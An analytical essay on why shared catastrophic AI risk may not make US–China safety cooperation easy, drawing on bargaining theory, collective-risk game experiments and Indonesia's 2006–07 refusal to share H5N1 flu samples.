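# Why shared catastrophic interests may still fail to produce AI safety cooperation

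## The claim, and what states would have to share

International cooperation on AI safety means that governments, companies and laboratories in different countries help one another find and reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The dangers that worry people most would cross borders. An AI system might help a small group make a new pathogen, or it might attack power grids or escape its operators' control. The United States and China, which build the most advanced systems, are rivals in trade, technology and military power. Many writers still expect them to cooperate on safety, because a catastrophe would hurt both.

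The history of influenza offers a test of that expectation. For more than fifty years, countries sent one another samples of flu virus so that all of them could learn of new strains and make matching vaccines. Then, while a deadly bird flu was spreading through Asia, the exchange ran into a long dispute over who would get the vaccines.

### Desirable, possible, easy

The argument for expecting cooperation starts from the reason rivals usually keep things from each other, which is that one side's gain is often the other's loss. A catastrophe that spares nobody removes that reason. No government comes out ahead if an engineered plague kills its own citizens along with everyone else's. Call the party that has what others need, such as a test result or an accident report, the *holder*, and the party that would receive and use it the *recipient*. Suppose that handing over one piece of information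 costs the holder *c*, in lost secrecy or lost advantage, and lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δ*p*. If the catastrophe would cost the holder *L*, then even a wholly selfish holder does better by sharing whenever

Δ*p* × *L* > *c*.

When *L* is very large, a tiny Δ*p* is enough. If a disaster would kill a million of the holder's own people, cutting its probability by one in ten thousand saves a hundred of them on average. This holds even if the holder doesn't trust the recipient or approve of its government.

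Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that no responsible country wants to unleash a catastrophe, and so "the bar for cooperation need not be high". A month earlier, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) based the case for cooperation on outcomes "catastrophic for all of them simultaneously". Castro (2025) called cooperation against cross-border harm "simply common sense" in a China Daily column, *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the challenge as "not whether to cooperate but where".

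Statements like these run together three claims that call for different evidence.

Shared stakes make cooperation *desirable* only in the sense that countries, taken together, would be safer with it than without it. Few people dispute this. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, finds a strong interest on both sides. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, consider it obvious that both countries want the human race to survive, but add that the countries' interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power.

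Shared stakes make cooperation *possible* in the sense that some arrangement exists that every party would prefer to none and that the parties could carry out. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) give a historical example in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and American engineers could explain the early devices without giving away weapons secrets.

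The claim that shared stakes make cooperation *easy* is much bolder. It means that the parties will settle on such an arrangement fairly quickly and keep to it, because the common danger removes their motive to hold out for more. Few writers use the word "easy", and Greminger hedges, but descriptions of cooperation as "common sense" or a low bar come close. The flu dispute tests this claim. If a holder faced the danger itself, knew it was deadly and still withheld for years, that would be strong evidence against the claim, even if the holder eventually gave way.

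Chatham House, the London policy institute, judges that geopolitical change, weak institutions and the power of private companies have made cooperation on AI "near impossible". It argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses, that China cannot accept inspections that would open confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outsiders, and that a durable system may come only after a crisis. These are good reasons to doubt that the two powers will sign an enforceable treaty, but weaker reasons to doubt that one would tell the other about an AI system running out of control.

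In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) takes a position between the two camps. Sheehan thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now, but that the two governments can share information about some emerging threats and how to test for them, each for its own security. On this view, trust is unrealistic and also unnecessary.

### What a pool would contain

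Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties endorse common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do something jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed. For collaboration, they cite a joint testing exercise by the American and British *AI safety institutes*, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. (Some of these bodies have since changed their names; Britain's is now the AI Security Institute.) Signing a statement requires a holder to give up almost nothing, so it is a poor test of whether cooperation is easy. Pooling is a better test because the holder has to hand something over.

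A pool would have five main parts. Two depend on *evaluations*, structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, run to judge its risks. The models that matter most are *frontier models*, the most capable at a given time.

| What the holder would share | Who holds it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a frontier model before release | The company that built it, and sometimes a home government that controls access | AI safety institutes and other outside testers, at home and abroad |
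| Evaluation results | The company, and any institute that has tested the model | Governments and developers that must judge the same model or a similar one |
| Testing methods | Companies, institutes and university researchers in several countries | Anyone whose own tests would miss a dangerous ability |
| Incident reports | The company where the incident happened, then the authority it reports to | Developers of similar systems, and other governments |
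| Warnings of a danger under way | The company or government that notices it first | Governments and operators of critical systems that it may reach next |

Companies hold most of this *risk information*, meaning facts that help others to judge or reduce an AI danger. Chatham House points out that regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models, cannot compel wholesale disclosure of safety test results, and rely on what developers report or the access they voluntarily grant. The British government gave its institute £100 million for two years, which is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. A government with these limits cannot simply produce the information itself.

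Governments are already starting to arrange early access within their own countries. An American executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which, according to GCSP, developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. A foreign institute needs a separate arrangement, and access for foreign testers became contentious in the 2026 dispute over British testing.

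Test results are harder to share than they might seem. A finding that a model can help build a biological weapon may reveal some of the dangerous knowledge itself, and Bucknall and colleagues single out evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities as work that could leak national security secrets. Testing methods look more promising. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes exchanging testing protocols and techniques for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sheehan considers sharing ways to test for dangerous new abilities one of the most valuable things American and Chinese officials could do, while granting that the line between learning to test for an ability and learning to build it is sometimes fine. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer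 and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. American researchers have the longer record in technical safety work, but Chinese regulators have years of experience with compulsory registration and testing, so each country would have knowledge to offer the other.

Laws on incident reporting have moved faster than diplomacy. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, including the theft of model weights; New York's RAISE Act sets a reporting deadline of about 72 hours; and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting, according to GCSP. These rules send reports to a domestic authority, so a foreign government depends on that authority or the company to share the information.

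In September 2026 Washington and Beijing moved towards warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for a system of such notices. Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for these incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". The agreement is evidence against the view that cooperation is nearly impossible, but only weak evidence that it is easy. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, neither side had said publicly by 17 November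 who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

### Why flu samples had to cross borders

Influenza viruses keep changing the surface proteins that the immune system recognises. A few small changes at the right places in one of these proteins, hemagglutinin, can let the virus escape antibodies from an earlier infection or vaccination. Virologists call this antigenic drift. Larger changes happen when two influenza A viruses infect the same cell and swap whole gene segments, which is how the 1957 and 1968 pandemic viruses arose. A vaccine made from last year's virus may therefore do little against this year's. *65 years of influenza surveillance by a World Health Organization‐coordinated global network* (Ziegler, Mamahit and Cox, 2018) recounts how American military doctors learned this in 1947, when the seasonal vaccine gave troops no significant protection. That same year,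 planners for the new World Health Organization (WHO) decided to fund a World Influenza Centre in London, and the WHO's international network of flu laboratories followed in 1952.

No country could do this work alone, because the strain that would reach it next winter might now be circulating on another continent. *Human Influenza Surveillance* (Layne, 2006) reports that by 2006 the network had 112 national centres in 83 countries, which collected about 160,000 samples a year. The national centres screened the samples and sent typical strains, and any that looked unusual, to one of four WHO collaborating centres, in the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia. Technicians there grew the virus in eggs or cell cultures and mixed it with antibodies raised against known strains. Flu virus makes red blood cells clump together, but antibodies that recognise the virus prevent this. If antibodies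 against the vaccine strain were much less effective against the new sample, usually by a factor of four, the virus had drifted.

Countries had to send the virus itself because this test needed live virus. Emailing a gene sequence was not enough, since scientists could not yet tell from it how well existing antibodies would recognise a new strain. Manufacturers also needed suitable virus to make the vaccine.

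The heads of the collaborating centres met twice a year to recommend strains for the next vaccine, in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern. According to Layne, manufacturers then had about six months to produce and distribute it, so a sample that arrived late was of little use. In 1997 a new strain named after Sydney spread too fast for the network to get it into the North American vaccine, which then protected poorly. Health officials blamed gaps in surveillance and the time that shipping and testing took, among other things.

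When a sample moved quickly, everyone who relied on it benefited. In 1968 the national centre in Hong Kong sent an unfamiliar virus to London, where scientists identified a new subtype, and the centres in London and Atlanta passed it on to vaccine makers and other national laboratories. In 1997 Hong Kong could not identify a virus from a child who had died, and sent it to laboratories in the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. It was H5N1, a bird flu that infected 18 people in the city that year and killed six.

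Conditions for sharing flu viruses were close to ideal. Governments knew what a flu pandemic could do, since the one in 1918 had killed 40 to 50 million people. Samples were small and cheap to send, a country that shared them stood to gain from a better-matched vaccine, and laboratories had been exchanging viruses for half a century. Greminger and Castro both cite the control of infectious disease as a precedent for AI, so supporters of the claim have themselves chosen this kind of example. If a shared deadly danger makes cooperation easy, governments should have found it easy to share flu viruses.

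The system was more fragile than it looked, for two reasons. First, Ziegler and colleagues note that vaccine use in the network's first two decades grew mainly in industralised countries, whereas H5N1 hit developing countries hard. Layne counts more than 60 human deaths in Vietnam, Thailand, Cambodia and Indonesia in the outbreaks that began in 2004. Second, as Fidler (2008) explains in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, the network ran on custom rather than a treaty, and the international health rules of 1969 neither covered influenza nor required countries to share samples of any disease. When Indonesia stopped sending its H5N1 samples towards the end of 2006, the WHO could not point to a clear legal duty that Indonesia had broken.

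## How parties with a common interest can still fail to agree

The condition Δ*p* × *L* > *c* compares sharing with never sharing, but a holder can usually also share later, on better terms. A government can fear a pandemic as much as its neighbours do and still withhold its virus samples if it expects recipients to eventually offer something for them. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps distinguish this motive from mistrust and the temptation to cheat.

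### Three games

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two parties, A and B, each choose whether to share or withhold. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by withholding, whether or not B shares. Withholding gets A 5 instead of 3 if B shares, and 1 instead of 0 if B withholds. B is in the same position, so both withhold and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had shared.

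The *stag hunt* takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together but can catch only a hare alone.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each party wants to share if the other shares and to withhold if the other withholds. Both sharing and both withholding are therefore *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither party can gain by changing its choice alone. Neither has a reason to cheat a partner who shares, but each risks losing out by sharing alone. With these payoffs, A should share only if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to share.

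The *battle of the sexes* is a game about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. In the version below, both parties want a deal, and there are two they could sign.

| | B chooses A's terms | B chooses B's terms |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses A's terms | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses B's terms | 0, 0 | 30, 70 |

Neither party would gain by breaking a deal, and neither doubts that the other wants one. They can still end up with nothing, because each is holding out for the deal that gives it 70.

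### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Pessimists about AI treaties often describe the race to build the most powerful systems as a prisoner's dilemma, a description that leaves out the danger such a system poses to the country that builds it. On their view, the United States and China might both prefer that nobody build one, but each would rather build one whatever the other does.

Suppose that the first side to build gains *W* if its system stays under control, and that the other side then loses *W*. With probability *q* the system escapes control, which costs each side *L*. If neither side builds, both get zero. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qL*, which is better than zero only if

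*q* < *W* / (*W* + *L*).

If *W* = 10 and *L* = 90, the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the dividing line is 10 percent. The table gives one side's expected payoff at one probability below that line and one above it. If both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | *q* = 5 percent | *q* = 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 5 | −10 |
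| Both sides build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

If the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, each side would rather hold back if the other does, which makes the race a stag hunt. If the catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, a probability of just over 1 percent would be enough to make it a stag hunt.

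This is a good answer to the claim that no agreement to hold back could ever be stable, but agreement is still difficult. A side that expects its rival to build does better by building too (−18 against −26), so each government needs to be confident that the other will hold back. More detailed models also include secrecy about how far each side has got. The governments also need similar estimates of *q*. If Washington estimates it at 5 percent and Beijing at 20, Washington will want to build even if it is sure that Beijing will stop, and Beijing, knowing this, will build as well.

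Sharing risk information is a different decision from holding back on building. Suppose each side has one useful finding. A side that shares its finding loses *c* but lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p* for both, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of *L* for each. If Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *c*, each side gains by sharing whatever the other does, and there is no dilemma. If Δ*p* × *L* is between *c*/2 and *c*, they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each would like the other's finding without giving up its own. The game is closer to a stag hunt if the findings are useful only together, as when one laboratory knows how an attack works and another knows how to test for it.

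In all these cases, the parties can share in many ways, which they will rank differently. Each would like its own testers to get access first and the other side to bear more of the burden. Even a holder that would rather share and get nothing in return than see the pool fail can gain by refusing for a while, if the other side gives in. Where the danger really is large and common to both, the battle of the sexes game therefore best describes the remaining problem.

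### Agreements that everyone prefers to none

Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, studied how states dealt with broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and remote sensing. He uses the states' interests and relative power to explain why some of these fields had international rules and others had none. The states mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agreements that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. For example, two neighbouring countries may both want to stop their radio stations from interfering with each other but disagree about who gets the better frequency.

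*Distributive bargaining* is a dispute over how to divide the gains from an agreement that all sides prefer to no agreement. The outcome depends heavily on each party's *outside option*, which is what it can get if it walks away. A state that loses little without a deal is freer to insist on its own terms.

Another school of thought holds that a state can refuse to cooperate because of how much the other side would gain. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that theorists hopeful about international institutions had misunderstood how the absence of a world government limits cooperation between states. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco writes that a state will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large. The concern is that a partner may later use its extra strength against that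 state.

Suppose two states each value a deal at their own gain minus half of their rival's. A 70–30 split is then worth 30 − 35 = −5 to the side with the smaller share, which would prefer no deal. An even split is worth 50 − 25 = 25 to each, so they should be able to agree on that. The even split becomes worthless only when a state minds its rival's gain as much as it values its own. Such a state would also be indifferent to a catastrophe that hurt both sides equally, and it is hard to believe that any government is.

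Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues more generally that relative gains can block a deal only if the parties can neither promise not to exploit a later advantage nor divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power. Fearon finds little evidence of such fears in the trade disputes that Grieco and others cite, where governments seemed worried about the prosperity of their industries. Snidal (1991) argues that relative gains matter most when there are only two states, and much less when there are more. This is least reassuring for frontier AI, where two countries are well ahead of the rest and where a safety technique may also make a system more capable.

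### How a long future helps and hurts

In a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play again and again, the threat of retaliation can keep both of them sharing. Suppose that each shares until the other withholds, and then withholds for good. Let *R* be the payoff when both share, *T* the payoff from withholding while the other shares, and *P* the payoff when both withhold. Let δ be the weight that a party gives to the next round relative to the present one. Sharing for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ). Withholding now brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when

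δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs in the first table, this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, so each party must value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

Fearon derives an equivalent condition in which a round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond, so better monitoring raises δ. For a government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the condition in this example holds if catching a cheat would take less than about seven years. But retaliation must still work by then, and Fearon notes that it may not if a move now changes bargaining power later. A secret lead in AI could have that effect.

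Fearon argues that caring more about the future can make it harder for states to reach an agreement, although the usual conclusion was that it makes cooperation easier. States have to choose an agreement before they can enforce one. In Fearon's model there are two possible deals, and each state waits for the other to concede. A state that cares a lot about the future has two reasons to hold out. It has more to gain from the better deal, because it will enjoy the advantage for longer, and it loses less by waiting, because an agreement next year is worth almost as much to it as one today.

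In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, measured against having no deal, and both governments discount the future at 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they wait a year on average to agree and have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. If the discount rate is 5 percent, the average wait doubles. Fearon also considers states that know how much they lose by going without a deal but can only guess how much the other loses. States that lose less hold out longer, and waiting becomes a way to prove that their losses are small.

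Trade talks follow this pattern. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, negotiators made the key concessions only just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to back down over farm subsidies. Fearon interprets part of the early Cold War the same way. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive and expected the Soviet Union to back down first.

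These cases don't prove that a longer future causes longer delays. Fearon concedes that discount rates are hard to measure and that talks also drag on because the subject is complex or because leaders need time to win support at home. Looking only at negotiations can also mislead, since states seldom bargain seriously over deals they think nobody could enforce. The two superpowers, for example, agreed to ban atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963, when each could easily detect the other's tests.

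Fearon's argument also points to a problem for plans to pool AI risk information. A permanent system would fix the terms for decades, so governments would have good reason to bargain hard over them. They would have less reason to do so over a short trial or an arrangement for a single emergency, although they may worry about the precedent. Fearon mentions that holdouts can come under pressure because other parties may go ahead without them. When talks on the Single European Act stalled, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area without Britain. That threat is weak against a party whose contribution nobody else can supply, such as the only country with samples of a new strain or access to a particular frontier model.

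### An example of holding out

Suppose cooperation is worth *S* = 100 in total. The side that waits longer gets a share of *a* = 0.7, or 70, and the side that gives in gets 30. Each side loses *c* = 2 for every month without a deal, where *c* now stands for the monthly loss from delay.

Winning the contest is worth 70 − 30 = 40 more than losing it, or (2*a* − 1)*S*. A side that waits another month pays 2 for some chance that the other will concede and hand it the extra 40. If that chance were higher than 5 percent, waiting would clearly pay and nobody would give in. If it were lower, both would give in at once. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side therefore concedes at a rate of

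*c* / ((2*a* − 1)*S*) = 2/40 = 0.05 a month.

Either side might concede, so the combined rate of concession is 0.1 a month and the average delay is 10 months. By then each side has lost 20, so waiting has used up 40 of the 100. On average, each side receives 50 and loses 20 to the delay, which leaves it with 30, the same amount it could have had by conceding on the first day.

| Total gain *S* | Share *a* | Monthly cost *c* to each side | Average delay | Lost by waiting |
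|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 months | 40 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 10 | 2 months | 40 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 4 | 10 months | 80 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 20 | 1 month | 40 |

Raising only the cost of delay to 10 makes the parties settle five times as fast, but each month is five times as costly, so they still waste 40. Doubling both *S* and *c* leaves the delay unchanged. This is a problem for the idea that higher stakes bring agreement. A worse catastrophe makes cooperation more valuable and each month without it more dangerous in the same proportion. If the better deal also becomes more attractive in that proportion, the parties have no new reason to give way.

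The last row shows the case where optimists are right. Cooperation is worth ten times as much and the loss from delay is ten times as large, but the difference between the two deals is still 40. The parties settle in a month on average and lose only 4 percent of the total. The effect of higher stakes therefore depends on whether the amount in dispute grows with them. If two governments are arguing about where to hold meetings, a greater danger should make them stop. But if the holder is asking for a share of whatever protection its information makes possible, a greater danger also raises the value of that share. For example, a deadlier flu virus makes a sample more valuable to vaccine makers and the vaccine more valuable to the country that sent the sample.

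The example assumes that the parties know each other's costs, don't discount the future and can choose between only two deals. In reality they could propose an even split, which would leave neither side a reason to hold out. Fearon notes that when parties can make any offer and know each other's position, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. But when they have private information, long delays are possible even if there are many ways to divide the gains.

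The same game has other equilibria. If both sides are certain that A will never give in, B should concede at once and take its 30, and nothing is wasted. The reverse, in which A concedes at once, is equally stable. In the equilibria between these two, one side has some chance of conceding at the start. The example shows that two rational parties may wait even when both know that waiting is wasteful. But because the game has several equilibria, it can't predict how long real talks will last or explain by itself why governments took until 2011 to settle the flu dispute.

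The losses from delay may also be hard to notice when the danger is a rare catastrophe. An average loss of 2 a month might be a one-in-a-thousand chance, each month, of losing 2,000. Most months would pass without a catastrophe, so a government could easily come to believe that holding out was harmless.

### Experiments with a shared disaster

Researchers have used games played for real money to test people's willingness to cooperate against a common loss. Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed the best-known one, the *collective-risk dilemma*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes this game and repeats it as a baseline. Six players started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left, and the money in the fund paid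 for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even at a 90 percent risk. If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player was sure to keep €20. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €36 at a 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. The failures at the lower risks are therefore not very surprising, but the groups that failed at 90 percent gave up money that all their members wanted.

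Part of the difficulty is the same as in the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* points out that any set of contributions that exactly meets the target is best for the group as a whole, even if some players contribute much more than others. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing, since no player can reach the target alone.

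Communication helps a great deal when players know how much they must contribute together to avoid a loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

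Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and that the loss was €15. Others knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided catastrophe. Another 20 groups were told only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and half of them were also uncertain about the loss. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of these groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups on average proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

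If everybody knows that the threshold is 150 chips and the others have bought 135, a player's own 15 chips decide whether the whole group loses. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets €0.05 back, but the chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to all ten players together, so uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

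Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how wide the range of possible thresholds could be before cooperation failed. In their model, the maximum width is the loss from catastrophe divided by the net cost of an expensive chip. With a loss of €15 and a net cost of €0.95, that is about 15.8 chips. They compared five ranges, with ten groups of ten students for each.

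| Possible thresholds | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | Four avoided it for certain; the other six had at least a 30 percent chance |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | One group had a 7 percent chance of avoiding it; the rest had none |

The change came between ranges 10 and 20 chips wide, as the model predicted. The figures in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment so closely that they probably come from the same groups. The second paper therefore shouldn't count as a fully separate confirmation of the basic effect.

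Independent evidence comes from Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Groups that knew the contribution target was $120 had a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 percent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Dannenberg and colleagues (2015), whose design they copied for these two settings, had found chances of 100 percent and about 42 percent. In another experiment, *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, control groups with a known target of 120 tokens contributed 121.88 on average.

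The finding has held up, but the size of the effect varies. Wide uncertainty almost eliminated cooperation in the single-round game and roughly halved the chance of success in the repeated games. Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84–$156 made no difference. Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised contributions in the second half and lifted the chance of success to 61 percent, though with so few groups this last increase could be random variation. An extra $2 from each player would have made those groups completely safe, but only two groups in ten paid enough.

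### When states disagree about how close the danger is

*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) counts climate action, pandemic response and the spread of AI among the problems that these games represent. It adds that some uncertainty about a threshold is manufactured through misinformation. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must become, or how weak its safeguards must be, before a catastrophe is likely. Governments that disagree about this are probably worse off than the students, who at least all saw the same range. A government may also benefit from understating the danger while it bargains, since a party that seems unworried can hold out for better terms.

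In the experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. If that carries over to AI, governments don't have to agree on how many people a catastrophe would kill, but they do need roughly similar views of where the danger begins. Evaluation results and incident reports could bring those views closer together. But those who hold this information may be withholding it to get better terms, so a dispute over terms can prolong the uncertainty that makes cooperation harder.

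Barrett and Dannenberg's formula implies that cooperation can survive more uncertainty when the potential loss is larger, which offers some support for the view that catastrophe unites people. If the students had stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would have moved to about 31.6 chips, and the model would predict success for the ranges from 140 to 160 and from 135 to 165. An AI disaster could be so damaging that the model would predict cooperation between states even under great uncertainty. But the two experiments did not test larger losses in this way, and the model assumes identical parties that all accept the same probabilities. It also assumes that disaster depends on total effort, whereas a single careless AI developer might be enough to cause one, however much the others had done.

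There are also more general reasons why results from students may not apply to states. The participants risked only pocket money, mostly had equal resources and would not be military rivals afterwards. When resources are unequal, people argue more sharply over who should pay. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players pay the maximum in the early rounds and let the other three pay nothing. The groups tended to continue that pattern, although pledges from the richer players greatly improved the chance of success.

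Governments also act on behalf of others. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* studied this in a laboratory experiment with 630 students from five German universities. Some groups made their own decisions, while others chose representatives to decide for them. The participants favoured representatives who practised extortion, which in this game means giving little and leaving the others to make up the difference. An experiment with representatives is closer to diplomacy than a game between individuals, and the result suggests that voters may reward a leader for holding out.

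States also have tools that the students lacked. They can inspect one another, write binding treaties and restrict trade with countries that refuse to join. But the rules of the threshold games did not let students withhold chips that the group needed and demand payment for them. A government can do this with a virus sample or the results of a dangerous test.

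## Indonesia's refusal to share bird flu samples

Indonesia found H5N1 bird flu in its poultry in December 2003 and confirmed its first human case in July 2005. *Indonesia's Decision to Withhold Influenza Virus Samples from the World Health Organization* (Fidler, 2007) reports that by 16 February 2007 the WHO had counted 81 human cases there and 63 deaths, more deaths than in any other country. The virus did not yet pass easily from person to person, but health officials feared that it would start to, and they wanted samples from the country with the most deaths.

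### How the sharing stopped

At first Indonesia sent all its human specimens to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and to Hong Kong University. In *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih and colleagues, 2008), four Indonesian scientists and officials, including the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, later explained why the country stopped. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) sets out their chronology.

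Indonesia's complaints begin in April 2006, when foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking or informing Indonesia. Other researchers offered Indonesians co-authorship only when a paper was nearly finished. In May eight members of one family caught the virus, counting one probable case, and seven died. Critics abroad complained that only a small circle of researchers could see the genetic data. Indonesia thought the criticism unfair, but it agreed to have all its sequences placed in GenBank, a public database. It also stopped sending samples abroad to confirm cases, though it still sent them to the CDC for risk assessment and vaccine development.

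Late in 2006 an Australian journalist told Indonesian officials that an Australian company was planning a vaccine based on a virus that Indonesia had given to the WHO's flu network. Indonesia then stopped sending samples. Elbe's *Haggling over viruses* (2010) dates the decision to December 2006, while Sedyaningsih and colleagues date it to January 2007. David Heymann, the WHO's head of communicable diseases, told reporters that the WHO had received no virus from Indonesia since the end of 2006 (CIDRAP News, *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged*, 2007).

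Indonesia's refusal became public in early February 2007, together with news of its talks with the American drug company Baxter. According to eFeedLink's *Indonesia to resume sharing bird flu samples if rules change* (2007), their memorandum provided that Indonesia would supply samples in return for Baxter's expertise in making vaccines. Other organisations, including the WHO, could have samples only if they did not pass them to commercial vaccine makers. Baxter described a looser arrangement in Gerhardsen's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007), saying that the memorandum was not a contract and gave it no exclusive rights. The company also said that it had received no samples and had encouraged Indonesia to share with the WHO as well.

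### The agreements of 2007

On 16 February, after five hours of talks, the WHO and the Indonesian health ministry announced that Indonesia would resume sharing samples. Heymann hoped to receive some within a week or two. But Supari told journalists that the answer was still "no, no, no" until there were new rules, according to a cable from the US Embassy in Jakarta (2007). On 27 February, Supari and Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, reached another agreement by telephone. A WHO official told the embassy that Indonesia would send samples as soon as Chan promised in writing to use them only for assessing health risks.

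A month later, after two days of meetings in Jakarta, Supari said that Indonesia would start sending viruses immediately. In return, the WHO promised not to pass them to commercial vaccine makers without the source country's permission, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO, Indonesia reach accord on virus sharing* (2007). No samples arrived in April. CIDRAP News reported that Indonesia now wanted a written guarantee. Another reason, an Indonesian official said in Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO moves closer to guidelines on avian flu sharing access* (2007), was that the WHO's 2005 guidelines on sharing had disappeared from its website.

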